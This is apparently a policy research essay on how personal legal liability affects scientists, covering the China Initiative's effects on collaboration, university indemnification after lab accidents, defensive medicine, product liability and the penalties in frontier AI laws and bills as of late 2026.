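J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project to use plasma technology on the wings of military drones. The Arms Export Control Act restricted the project's technical data. In September 2008 a jury convicted Roth of conspiring with a Knoxville company, exporting 15 "defense articles" (all technical data) to a Chinese citizen, and defrauding his university of his honest services. In July 2009, when he was 72, a judge sentenced him to four years in prison, according to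 the U.S. Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. An official said the sentence should warn anyone who "knowingly discloses restricted military data".

Many academics saw Roth's conviction, the first of its kind against an American professor, as a broader warning. Dolgin, in *University tightens oversight of sensitive research*, reported that Roth had shared the information with two graduate students, one from China and one from Iran, and that colleagues elsewhere feared punishment for unintentional slips. David Brady, who ran export compliance at Virginia Polytechnic Institute, said that faculty members who knew the facts did not want to be "individually challenged" and wanted their university's support.

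The University of Tennessee's export-control officer told Dolgin that Roth's project had "slipped through the cracks". The university responded to the case by setting up electronic flags for suspicious payments, travel, grant proposals and contracts, and it began training researchers in the rules. These measures could improve care by catching accidental exports before they happened, but they also moved part of the decision from the professor to a compliance office. Nobody seems to have counted how many violations they prevented or how many foreign students they kept off projects.

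### The China Initiative

In November 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage. According to *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025), only a small share of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Many were "research integrity" cases, mostly against scientists accused of taking federal money without disclosing all their Chinese posts and income.

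The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had started its own investigations in August 2018. By July 2021 the disclosed cases involved at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and 90% of the cases concerned money from China or activities there. Some scientists lost their grants or their jobs, and a few faced criminal investigation.

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) report in *Caught in the Crossfire* that the Initiative openly investigated about 150 academics and charged two dozen. The best-known defendant was Gang Chen, a former head of mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Officers arrested Chen on 14 January 2021. By the time prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later, Chen's laboratory had closed and the research group had dispersed. As with J. Robert Oppenheimer's security hearing, most of the damage did not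 depend on a criminal conviction.

Chen's colleagues had reason to think the same could happen to them. Among scientists who answered the question in a survey by Xie and colleagues, 80% said their university had encouraged collaboration with China before 2018, and 3.4% said it still did. A joint appointment that a university had welcomed in 2015 could therefore lead to an investigation in 2019. Scientists could stop making new ties, but they could not undo old ones or be certain that every past form was complete. Critics also accused the government of choosing its targets by ethnicity, which made careful paperwork seem less useful as protection.

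According to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*, the Justice Department ended the Initiative on 23 February 2022 and adopted a broader strategy against threats from foreign states. The NIH investigations continued. *Pandora's Box* reports that in 2024 NIH director Monica Bertagnolli acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers.

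### What scientists of Chinese descent said

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. They found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers, of whom 51 percentage points felt unsafe and 21 were unsure, and that 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among respondents who had held a federal grant, 45% wanted to avoid applying for federal grants, compared with 34% of all respondents. The question asked whether they had considered avoiding grants, so it does not show how many stopped applying.

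Still, the survey comes closer than any other evidence in these fields to isolating fear of personal liability. Of the 445 people who wanted to avoid grants, 84% said they feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures. Two-thirds worried that working with Chinese partners would bring suspicion on them.

The survey's main weakness is self-selection. The Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Chen's arrest, sent it through professional and alumni associations, and nobody knows how many people received it. People who felt harmed were more likely to answer, and respondents knew the survey's purpose. Xie and colleagues say both biases probably exaggerate the Initiative's effect. They compare their results with two earlier surveys, one by the University of Michigan and one by the University of Arizona with the Committee of 100, a Chinese-American organisation.

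| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Safety | Federal grants | Leaving the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 1,304 | Unknown | 51% felt unsafe | 34% had considered avoiding them | 61% had thought about it |
| Michigan | 295 | 32% | 59% did not feel safe | 28% had considered avoiding them | 32% had thought about Asia, 26% about other regions |
| Arizona, Chinese surnames only | 1,060 | 6.8%, including other respondents | 51% feared government surveillance | 38% found funding harder to get because of their origin | 42% said investigations had affected their plans |

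The Michigan survey is the most useful check because its response rate is known. Even if none of the people who ignored it felt unsafe or considered avoiding grants, about 19% of those invited felt unsafe and about 9% considered avoiding grants. Those are low estimates for the five universities it covered.

Xie's sample also overrepresented engineers and older people compared with census data on Chinese-born academics, which affects the headline figures. Engineers and full professors were more likely to consider avoiding grants, so the 45% is probably too high for the whole group. Junior faculty were more likely to think about leaving, so the 61% is too low. The comparison is rough because the census group includes some researchers outside the tenure track.

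The survey took place during the pandemic, when hostility towards Asian Americans had risen, and 83% of respondents reported insults outside work in the previous year. In Xie and colleagues' statistical model, which adjusts for academic rank, field and other answers, people who were often insulted had about three times the odds of thinking about leaving as people who never were. Insults had no clear connection with avoiding grants, but respondents who feared doing research in the United States had about four times the odds of avoiding them as those who did not. Thoughts of leaving therefore reflect both hostility and fear of the government, while avoiding grants is more plausibly a response to the legal threat. But all these answers come from one questionnaire, and a generally anxious person may give anxious answers throughout.

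Avoiding federal money could also work against the government's aims. Federal grants carry conditions on safety, disclosure and foreign partners. A scientist who switches to private funding escapes many of these conditions, so officials may know less about the research than before.

### Who left

Xie and colleagues also counted scientists with Chinese surnames who published their first paper from an American institution and later published only from Chinese ones. They conclude that returns to China, already increasing, sped up after 2018, but their yearly counts support a weaker conclusion.

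| Field | Left in 2015 | Left in 2018 | Left in 2021 | Growth, 2015–2018 | Growth, 2018–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and computer science | 110 | 196 | 298 | 78% | 52% |
| Mathematics and physical science | 279 | 416 | 639 | 49% | 54% |
| Life science | 294 | 393 | 478 | 34% | 22% |
| Social sciences and others | 32 | 57 | 75 | 78% | 32% |
| Total | 715 | 1,062 | 1,490 | 49% | 40% |

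Between 2015 and 2018, annual departures rose by about 116 scientists a year. At that pace, about 3,880 scientists would have left from 2019 to 2021, and 3,878 did. A trend starting in 2010 predicts about 3,700 departures, roughly 170 fewer than the actual number, an excess of 5%. Departures grew most slowly among life scientists, whom the NIH was investigating.

These numbers do not rule out that the Initiative drove some scientists away. The pandemic closed borders in 2020 and may have held back people who wanted to go. The total then rose by 275 in 2021, the largest increase in the series. A move also enters the data only when the scientist publishes from China, so some departures that the Initiative caused would appear after 2021. But China was spending heavily to attract scientists throughout, and the counts alone cannot show how much of the movement was due to that spending and how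 much to American pressure. Individual cases are no easier to interpret. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced a return to China in 2019, and a widely shared article on Chinese social media thanked Donald Trump for sending back scientists like Zhu.

### Fewer partners, less cited work

The best evidence of changed behaviour comes from publications. In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) studied more than 113,000 life scientists who led research in the United States. The affected group was the 35,140 who had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014, and the comparison group was the 78,086 who had published with partners in other foreign countries but not in China. Jia and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, comparing how each group's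 work changed from 2015–2018 to 2019–2021.

The number of papers by the affected scientists indexed in PubMed, the main index of medical research, fell by 2.1% relative to the comparison group. Citations to those papers fell by 10.1%, and citations to all their papers by 10.5%. Jia and colleagues cannot say how much of the drop in citations came from weaker papers and how much from other scientists' reluctance to cite them. Papers with Chinese partners declined by about 6%, and new partners in other countries did not make up for the loss.

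Direct punishment cannot explain most of the decline. The 214 scientists in the disclosed NIH cases equal about 0.6% of the affected group. Even if all of them had stopped publishing, the group's citations would have fallen by less than 1%, unless they were much more cited than their colleagues. Universities with publicly known investigations also showed no larger decline than others. The decline was larger in fields that had relied more on Chinese collaboration, and it was more strongly related to that reliance than to NIH funding.

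Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists to help explain the decline. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years, and one of these had nearly shut down the laboratory. Others said they could legally continue working with Chinese partners, but that any reporting mistake might bring intense scrutiny. They also had to keep consulting administrators about changing rules. Some lost access to equipment in China or to the graduate students they had recruited through their partners there, and several changed their research topics. Fear, the burden of compliance and lost resources all appear in these accounts, but 12 interviews are too few to show how much each contributed to the decline.

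The pandemic is a serious complication, because China's border controls affected people with Chinese partners more than people with partners in Europe. Jia and colleagues note that the decline began in 2019 and that leaving out papers on COVID-19 did not change the result. The two groups also differed from the start, with the affected scientists publishing about twice as many papers. Adjusting for earlier productivity and ethnicity reduced the estimated fall in PubMed citations from about 19% to 10%, so any difference Jia and colleagues failed to adjust for could matter too.

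Aghion and colleagues compared researchers in China who had worked closely with American co-authors and had no European ones with researchers in China who had worked closely with European co-authors and had no American ones. After 2018, relative to the second group, the first group's yearly citations fell by 6% and its number of papers in the most cited journals fell by about 9%. China's border controls applied to both groups, so the pandemic is less of a problem for this comparison. The study treats all the American restrictions of 2018 as one event, so it can't isolate the Initiative's effect.

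Most of these researchers were beyond the reach of American prosecutors and did not depend on American grants, so they probably lost work because their American partners withdrew or could no longer get money or permission to continue. In the Arizona survey, which Aghion and colleagues cite, 16% of US scientists who had recently done research involving China had ended or suspended a collaboration early. Of these, 61%, or about one in ten of all the scientists with such research, said they wanted to distance themselves from Chinese partners because of the Initiative.

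The total number of papers lost is less certain. Aghion and colleagues calculate that Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 without the restrictions, compared with the actual 60,000. This assumes that the losses among the scientists they studied are representative of the whole country. Another study with a similar design found a considerably smaller effect.

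### The security case

The government had real reasons for concern. Roth gave foreign students restricted data from a weapons project. A funder that doesn't know about a scientist's second salary can't judge whether the scientist is double-billing or whether a foreign state has a claim on the results. In an earlier version of their paper, *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (2022), Jia and colleagues mention that Stoff and Tiffert found American institutions collaborating with Chinese ones linked to the military, including some involved in mass surveillance. Disclosure rules are a fairly mild response to such problems, and enforcing them probably made scientists fill in forms more carefully. In Xie's survey, 42% of respondents had received a disclosure inquiry from their own university within two years.

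There is much less evidence that the prosecutions protected secrets. In the editorial *The China Initiative must end* (2022), Thorp, the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, argued that the government had found little if any evidence that trade secrets had reached China prematurely. The Initiative may have deterred some thefts without leaving any record of it. But the cases mostly punished omissions on forms, so they mainly taught scientists to have fewer foreign ties to report. They gave virologists and chemists no reason to handle dangerous materials more safely, and none of the studies measured whether anyone did. Jia and colleagues found losses across most institutions, including in fields with no obvious bearing on national security.

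### New pressure in 2026

Academics again report more investigations. Seth (2026), in *‘China Initiative 2.0’*, reported that immigration lawyers and activists saw increased targeting of Chinese scientists under the second Trump administration. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who spoke at the Asian American Scholar Forum in June, agreed. Samson (2026), in *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*, reported Fisher's remark that most of the investigations had not yet led to charges. Chen's case suggests that the investigations could still frighten colleagues.

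The exemption for fundamental research still stood in March 2026, but Mayer Brown describes growing pressure on it. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 called for more protection of university research, and the Biden administration told agencies how to carry it out. A bill introduced in September 2025 would deny federal money for fundamental research with a wide range of Chinese institutions. Another proposal would have made universities track some Pentagon-funded researchers after they changed jobs, but Congress left it out of its latest defence act.

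Agencies can also stop a collaboration without changing the exemption, which protects researchers from export penalties but not from losing a grant. In July 2026 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American basic science, announced that it would ban its grant holders from using its money to work with organisations on US restricted lists. Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, notes that the agency had previously decided case by case. Under the agency's *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, leading researchers on a project may not hold a post with a listed organisation or take research support from one while the grant lasts, and must certify this when they apply. The agency plans to start the ban during the fiscal year that began in October 2026. It says that case-by-case safeguards were insufficient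 and that matching the Pentagon's approach will reduce paperwork.

In August the Pentagon gave 30 universities two weeks to review their foreign partnerships and end any that it considered a problem, or lose funding. An official said the group included Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Johns Hopkins, according to the Associated Press report *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (2026). The Pentagon said it wanted to protect publicly funded research from theft. The American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. The review covered suspected ties to 130 institutes in China, Russia and Iran, including civilian universities, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon scrutinizes US university ties to China, Russia, Iran*. Peck (2026) reported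 in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* that by October institutions were cutting ties to comply. In these cases a university could end a professor's collaboration whether or not the professor feared personal liability.

Unlike the disclosure prosecutions, a published list tells scientists which partners are forbidden. Calfee and Craswell's analysis of vague rules suggests that people should then have less reason to avoid lawful partners. The new certificate gives them more reason, because it is one more form on which a mistake could bring an accusation. Economists could test which effect is stronger by counting papers written with Chinese universities that are not on the lists. If the number of those papers falls too, the ban itself is unlikely to be the cause, and the most likely explanations would be fear or cautious university lawyers.

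## Who bears the penalty: employers, lawyers and insurers

The universities that cut foreign ties in October 2026 made that decision for their professors. In most fields, an employer can weaken a legal threat to a researcher by paying for the defence, or forbid work that the researcher would have risked. The best measurements of how much fear remains when someone else pays come from medicine, because economists could compare patients who can sue with patients who can't.

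### What an employer can take over

Indemnification can cover the cost of a defence, the damages, or both. Defence costs start long before a verdict, and innocent people face them too. Tom Foral, the student with the anthrax samples, accepted a deal because lawyers were too expensive, so paid legal help would probably have mattered more to him than a promise to cover damages. Employers can buy insurance for these costs, but large ones often self-insure, setting aside their own money for claims.

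Protection from employers and insurers is weakest against criminal penalties. Insurers generally refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing, and some laws forbid reimbursement. Under the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bans bribing foreign officials, a company may not pay a fine that a court imposes on its employee.

California requires public employers, including the state university, to defend their staff in most civil suits over their work. In criminal cases the employer may choose to pay for the defence, but only if it decides that the defence serves its own interests and that the employee acted in good faith. A professor can't be sure before an accident that the university will pay for a criminal defence, which makes the warnings some administrators gave their faculty after the Harran case more plausible.

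### The cost of defending Harran

The University of California paid for Patrick Harran's defence. Chemistry World and *The price of a lab accident* (Buntz, 2026) both put the cost at $4.5 million. Billing records obtained for a Los Angeles Times report, *UCLA's legal fees in fatal lab fire case neared $4.5 million* (2014), confirm the total but show that it also covered the university's own defence. Harran's main law firm charged about $3.1 million.

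| Consequence | Size | Who bore it |
|---|---|---|
| State safety fine | $31,875 | The university |
| Harran's main law firm | About $3.1 million | The university's self-insurance fund |
| The regents' main law firm | Nearly $1.3 million | The university's self-insurance fund |
| Scholarship in Sheharbano Sangji's name | $500,000 | The university |
| Laboratory safety improvements | More than $20 million | The university |
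| Payment to a burn centre | $10,000 | Harran |
| Community service | 800 hours | Harran |
| Summer teaching | Five summers, as agreed | Harran |
| Loss of the AAAS fellowship | No price | Harran |

Harran's payment was about 0.3% of what his main law firm charged. The legal spending probably changed the outcome as well. For nearly two years after the regents settled, his lawyers filed repeated motions and refused any plea that carried a conviction, a defense few professors could have afforded. But the university could not remove the risk of prison.

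UCLA called the spending its "right and obligation", and it also had a financial reason to defend Harran. Russ Phifer, the safety specialist, told Chemistry World that Harran brought the university $2 million to $4 million a year in research funds and that a conviction would have made his position untenable. By that estimate, Harran's main law firm cost about as much as one year of his grants. A university might be less generous to a postdoctoral researcher who brings in no money.

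Employers can also have to pay civil claims over laboratory accidents. In 2016 a gas tank exploded at the University of Hawaii and the postdoctoral researcher Thea Ekins-Coward lost an arm. Buntz reports that the workplace safety fine was $115,500, later cut to $69,300, and that the university settled with her in 2024 for $6.7 million. A professor who expects the university to pay such a settlement has less financial reason to take care, unless the university applies its own pressure.

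### Lawyers who represent the institution

A university's lawyers act for the university, whose interests can differ from the professor's. The regents and Harran had separate law firms, and when the regents settled, the case against Harran continued.

Institutional lawyers have good reason to be cautious. If a borderline experiment succeeds, most of the benefit goes to the researcher and the public, but if it goes wrong, the whole university may be penalized. A May 2025 executive order increased that risk by letting US officials attribute a virologist's breach to the institution. A careful lawyer may therefore refuse an experiment that the researcher would have risked and society would have wanted. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens.

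Legal advice can also delay safety improvements. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, explain that lawyers urge makers of medical devices to think carefully before redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because the new design could be used as evidence that the old one was defective. States differ on whether courts admit such evidence. The advice does not always prevail, as UCLA rewrote its safety rules while it faced possible charges.

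### Professors who ignore the safety office

Universities also employ safety officers to make researchers obey the rules, but these officers have little power over the most successful professors. *Constructing Consequences for non-compliance* (2021), a summary published by a group of chemical safety specialists, describes universities as half collegial and half bureaucratic. Professors govern themselves by discussion and consensus, while safety officers work in the bureaucracy.

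*Rank Has Its Privileges* (Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey, 2022, Journal of Business Ethics) examined inspection records from 236 laboratories at a large American research university between 2006 and 2010. Inspectors used the same checklist throughout and recorded 5,057 violations, ranging from untidiness to missing protective equipment. After adjustment for laboratory size, publications, department and the professor's background, laboratories run by tenured professors had about 2.9 more violations than those run by untenured ones. Better-funded laboratories also had more violations.

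The evidence on funding is weaker than the evidence on tenure. When Basbug and colleagues compared each laboratory with itself over time, violations rose with funding, but the result was significant only at the 10% level. A better-funded laboratory may also do more hazardous work than its publications and staff numbers reflect.

In 105 interviews, safety staff said some senior professors denied that a rule mattered, disputed the inspectors' findings, or delegated the problem to a student or laboratory manager. One professor whose laboratory had the same faults for several years said he had kept getting the findings but "didn't think they were important". He became more involved after a faculty committee stepped in. Basbug and colleagues did not interview the professors and stress that only a small part of the faculty behaved this way.

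The university's strongest threat came in a third letter, which warned that the university would close the laboratory and notify any federal funders. The letter always produced a response, although the university had never closed a laboratory over safety violations. Nagin's work suggests that a threat nobody carries out should deter weakly. Perhaps the professors didn't know that no laboratory had been closed, or weren't willing to take even a small chance of losing theirs and angering their funders.

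These findings help explain why personal liability appeals to safety campaigners. A tenured professor can ignore an inspector and leave the paperwork to a student, but would have to serve any prison sentence personally.

### Doctors whose patients cannot sue

Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order tests or treatment mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The practice is hard to measure because nearly every patient can sue. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found an exception in the US military's health system, which covers service members and their families.

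| Patient | Treated by military doctors on a base | Treated at a civilian facility under contract |
|---|---|---|
| Active-duty service member | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Family member or retiree | Can sue | Can sue |

Care on a base might be cheaper for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. To allow for this, Frakes and Gruber used difference-in-differences, comparing the gap between base and civilian care for service members with the same gap for families and retirees. They also studied base hospital closures, which moved service members from places where they couldn't sue to places where they could.

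*Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a study by Frakes and Gruber. Their data covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013, and their analysis focused on hospital inpatients. Under both methods they used, patients who could not sue received about 5% less care. These patients also had 22% less diagnostic testing. Data on deaths and readmissions gave no evidence that they did worse, though Frakes and Gruber did not regard that as conclusive.

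If the extra tests brought no benefit, they are a case of overdeterrence. But service members are healthier than the general population, so the result may not hold for sicker patients. Military doctors are also more likely than other doctors to receive a salary. They are therefore less likely to have ordered the extra tests for profit, but the effect could be larger or smaller where doctors earn money from each test.

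The most useful detail for researchers is that the government pays the damages when military doctors commit malpractice against family members on a base. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Medical Malpractice and the Feres Doctrine* (2023) explains that these patients sue the United States. Service members still can't sue, though since December 2019 they have been able to file a claim for compensation. Even though the government pays, the first comparison suggests that military doctors did more for patients who could sue. A hospital-wide testing rule probably doesn't explain this, because it would apply to both groups.

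Military doctors don't pay settlements or judgments themselves, but they still have reason to worry about their careers. *Understanding Medical Liability In Military Medicine* (Stankus, 2009) describes how a central committee reviews each doctor involved after a settlement or judgment. If the committee finds negligence, the doctor's name goes into the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record that can affect later jobs.

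Lawsuits also take time. Seabury, Chandra and colleagues (2013), in *On Average, Physicians Spend Nearly 11 Percent of Their 40-Year Careers*, analysed records of 40,916 doctors covered by one insurer. The average doctor spent 50.7 months of a career with an unresolved malpractice claim. Insurance can pay for the lawyers during those months, but the doctor still lives with the uncertainty. Harran's case was dismissed almost ten years after the fire.

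An employer's promise to pay should therefore reduce researchers' fear without removing it. The same remaining fear could lead doctors to order more tests but researchers to run fewer experiments. Extra tests cost a doctor little because someone else pays for them, whereas extra precautions usually take up a scientist's own research time. Scientists can also drop a risky project more easily than a doctor can turn away a hospital patient.

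### When the company is liable

Much of the evidence on liability and innovation concerns companies that make products, and it is more favourable to liability than critics expect. Liability makes new products more expensive, but it also gives companies a reason to invent safer ones.

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Companies with higher expected liability costs spent more on research, except at very high levels of liability, where the effect was negative. At the average level, research spending relative to company size was 15% higher. The study compared different companies rather than the same company before and after a change, so the cause could run the other way. Companies that do more research may launch more untested products and so pay more for insurance.

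In a 2017 study, Galasso and Luo found that patents on medical devices fell when American states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits. They suggest that doctors who worry less about lawsuits are less eager to buy devices that prevent injuries, so companies have less reason to develop them.

The main exception involves suppliers. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its implants failed. Patients could not recover much from Vitek, so many sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. Vitek's inability to pay, the problem Shavell describes, had moved the threat of lawsuits to a company with a small part in the harm. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants frightened other suppliers at about the same time. In January 1993 DuPont complained to its implant customers of the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of doing business with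 them, in a letter that Galasso and Luo reproduce.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others after 1990. The evidence suggests that the loss of materials was a main cause, because American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which had better access to other suppliers. Patients' distrust of implants and implant makers' fear of being sued themselves could also have reduced patenting, but foreign companies faced similar pressures.

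DuPont's polymer research did not decline, since implants were a tiny part of its business. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patents recovered gradually, starting four or five years later. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the value of any injuries avoided.

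Actual lawsuits have had a narrower effect. In Galasso and Luo's 2024 study of 45 leading device companies, a company facing mass litigation was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the same category while the case lasted, about seven years on average. Applications recovered soon afterwards, other product categories were unaffected, and patenting did not slow. Devices introduced during and after the litigation were safer than earlier ones.

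A company can earn money from a safer product, but a professor usually earns nothing extra from a safer experiment, so the positive results for companies may not carry over to personal liability. DuPont's withdrawal is a closer parallel to a university's caution, because DuPont earned little from implants and could lose a great deal, just as a university may gain little from one risky project but could lose grants across every department.

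### Managers who must answer personally

Governments can also make a company's managers personally accountable and stop the company from paying their fines. Britain did this for banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Making a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail is a separate criminal offence, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

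The Financial Conduct Authority, one of the two regulators, bars firms from paying the fines it imposes on employees or insuring against them, though insurance can cover the cost of a defence. The government dropped a plan to make managers prove they had taken reasonable steps, so the regulators have to show that a manager did not. In the best-known case, regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 in 2018 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower.

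The Prudential Regulation Authority, the other regulator, evaluated the regime in 2020 and relied heavily on what firms told it. Most firms said the regime had improved behaviour, but they were answering their own regulator, and the evaluation had no comparison group of similar banks without the regime. It therefore can't show whether managers changed because they feared a personal penalty or because writing down their duties made clear who had to act.

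That distinction matters for laboratories, where written duties would be easy to introduce. A signed statement that a professor is responsible for protective equipment and training would make it harder for the professor to leave both to a student. If most of the benefit in banking came from such statements, universities could get much of the same benefit without threatening anyone with prison. A university could test this by introducing the statements in some departments before others and comparing their inspection records.

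## What AI developers and outside evaluators are exposed to

British regulators can fine a bank manager personally for a failure in that manager's area. The laws written specifically for frontier AI in California, New York and the European Union do not impose such fines on an AI company's managers or engineers. AI staff can still face prison or damages under older laws on export control, trade secrets and hacking, and can be sued over deaths. Members of Congress and a Tennessee state senator have also proposed prison terms for building certain kinds of AI.

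| Law or proposal | Position in December 2026 | Who pays | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | The company | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The company | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | The Commission can fine since August 2026 | The provider, almost always a company | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
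| US export control law | In force | Companies and individuals | For a wilful breach by an individual, 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill in Congress | Companies and individuals | 20 years in prison; for a company, dissolution |
| Tennessee's SB 1493 | Bill introduced in December 2025 | Developers who knowingly train certain chatbots | A Class A felony, which carries at least 15 years |

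### Company fines in California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first US state law specifically on frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The Attorney General enforces the law and can seek a civil penalty.

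Legislators weakened the penalties before the bill passed. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, they cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold would pay at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for one violation.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047 (2024), came closer to imposing personal liability. Early versions would have required developers of the largest models to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Opponents warned that engineers could go to jail, and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie. Legislators removed the perjury clause in August, and Newsom vetoed the bill in September. The warnings came mostly from people lobbying against the bill, so they are weak evidence of what engineers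 feared.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The Act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The new office and the Attorney General can enforce the Act against large frontier developers, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The Act exempts academic research, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so the duties it places on companies do not apply to university scientists.

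### European fines

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models, restrict their sale and fine providers that break the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's turnover, whichever is higher, so the largest developers face far bigger fines in Europe than in either American state.

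The AI Act defines a provider as a "natural or legal person" that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. In theory, a programmer working alone who released a powerful model could therefore owe the fine. If a company released the model, the company would be the provider, and the employees who trained it could not owe the fine.

### Federal proposals and limits on liability

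Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but only Congress or a court can override those laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would override them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September Senate negotiators were discussing a broader draft that would override state AI laws, let the government block unsafe models and place a duty of care on AI companies (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Another proposal, summarised in *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* by Sen. Blackburn's office, would also place a duty on AI companies to prevent and reduce foreseeable harm to users.

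A duty of care is the kind of vague standard that Calfee and Craswell analysed, since developers would not know how much testing is enough until a court ruled. But these proposals place the duty on the company, so any excess caution would come mainly from its lawyers rather than from researchers afraid for themselves. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) forecasts that November's midterm elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

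Some legislators want to reduce developers' liability instead. Under a bill before the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3444, the developer of an AI model that cost more than $100 million in computing would not be liable for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, even if it had been careless. In return, it would have to publish a safety protocol and follow it before release, and publish a report on the model. In Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model, a regulator assesses the risk before a company gets such protection, but under the Illinois bill the developer would write its own protocol to meet the bill's requirements. The exemption covers the developer, but it is unclear whether it would also protect an engineer whom a victim sued individually.

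### Proposals with prison terms

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill has two definitions of superintelligence: any system that outperforms people at most kinds of task, and any system that could plan and bring about humanity's destruction or loss of power. Work on models trained with 10^25 operations or more, a tenth of California's threshold, would have to stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such models.

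The most far-reaching part of the bill concerns "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill lists six traits that could lead to superintelligence and would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors' press release described current models as able to do both. *Reason* is a libertarian magazine that generally opposes regulation, but its main point rests on the bill's wording and the sponsors' description of today's AI.

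The list of banned activities determines who could go to prison. "Develop" would cover engineers, "fund" would cover investors, and "possess" could cover a professor who downloads a model with one of the traits. "Possess" could also cover an outside evaluator who keeps a copy for testing, unless an exception protected them. Criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a researcher could commit a crime by ignoring strong signs that a model had a banned trait.

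*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, compares the bill's 20-year maximum prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what it calls the "corporate death penalty". If Nagin's findings on prison apply here, the length of the term would matter less than whether prosecutors brought any cases. The bill would also be easier to break by accident than a ban on building nuclear weapons, because a developer may not know what a model can do until after training it.

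Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that the bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. In November Casar called for a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. According to *Reason*, the existing bill uses that phrase once and does not define it, so a narrower bill would need a definition that engineers could apply to their own work.

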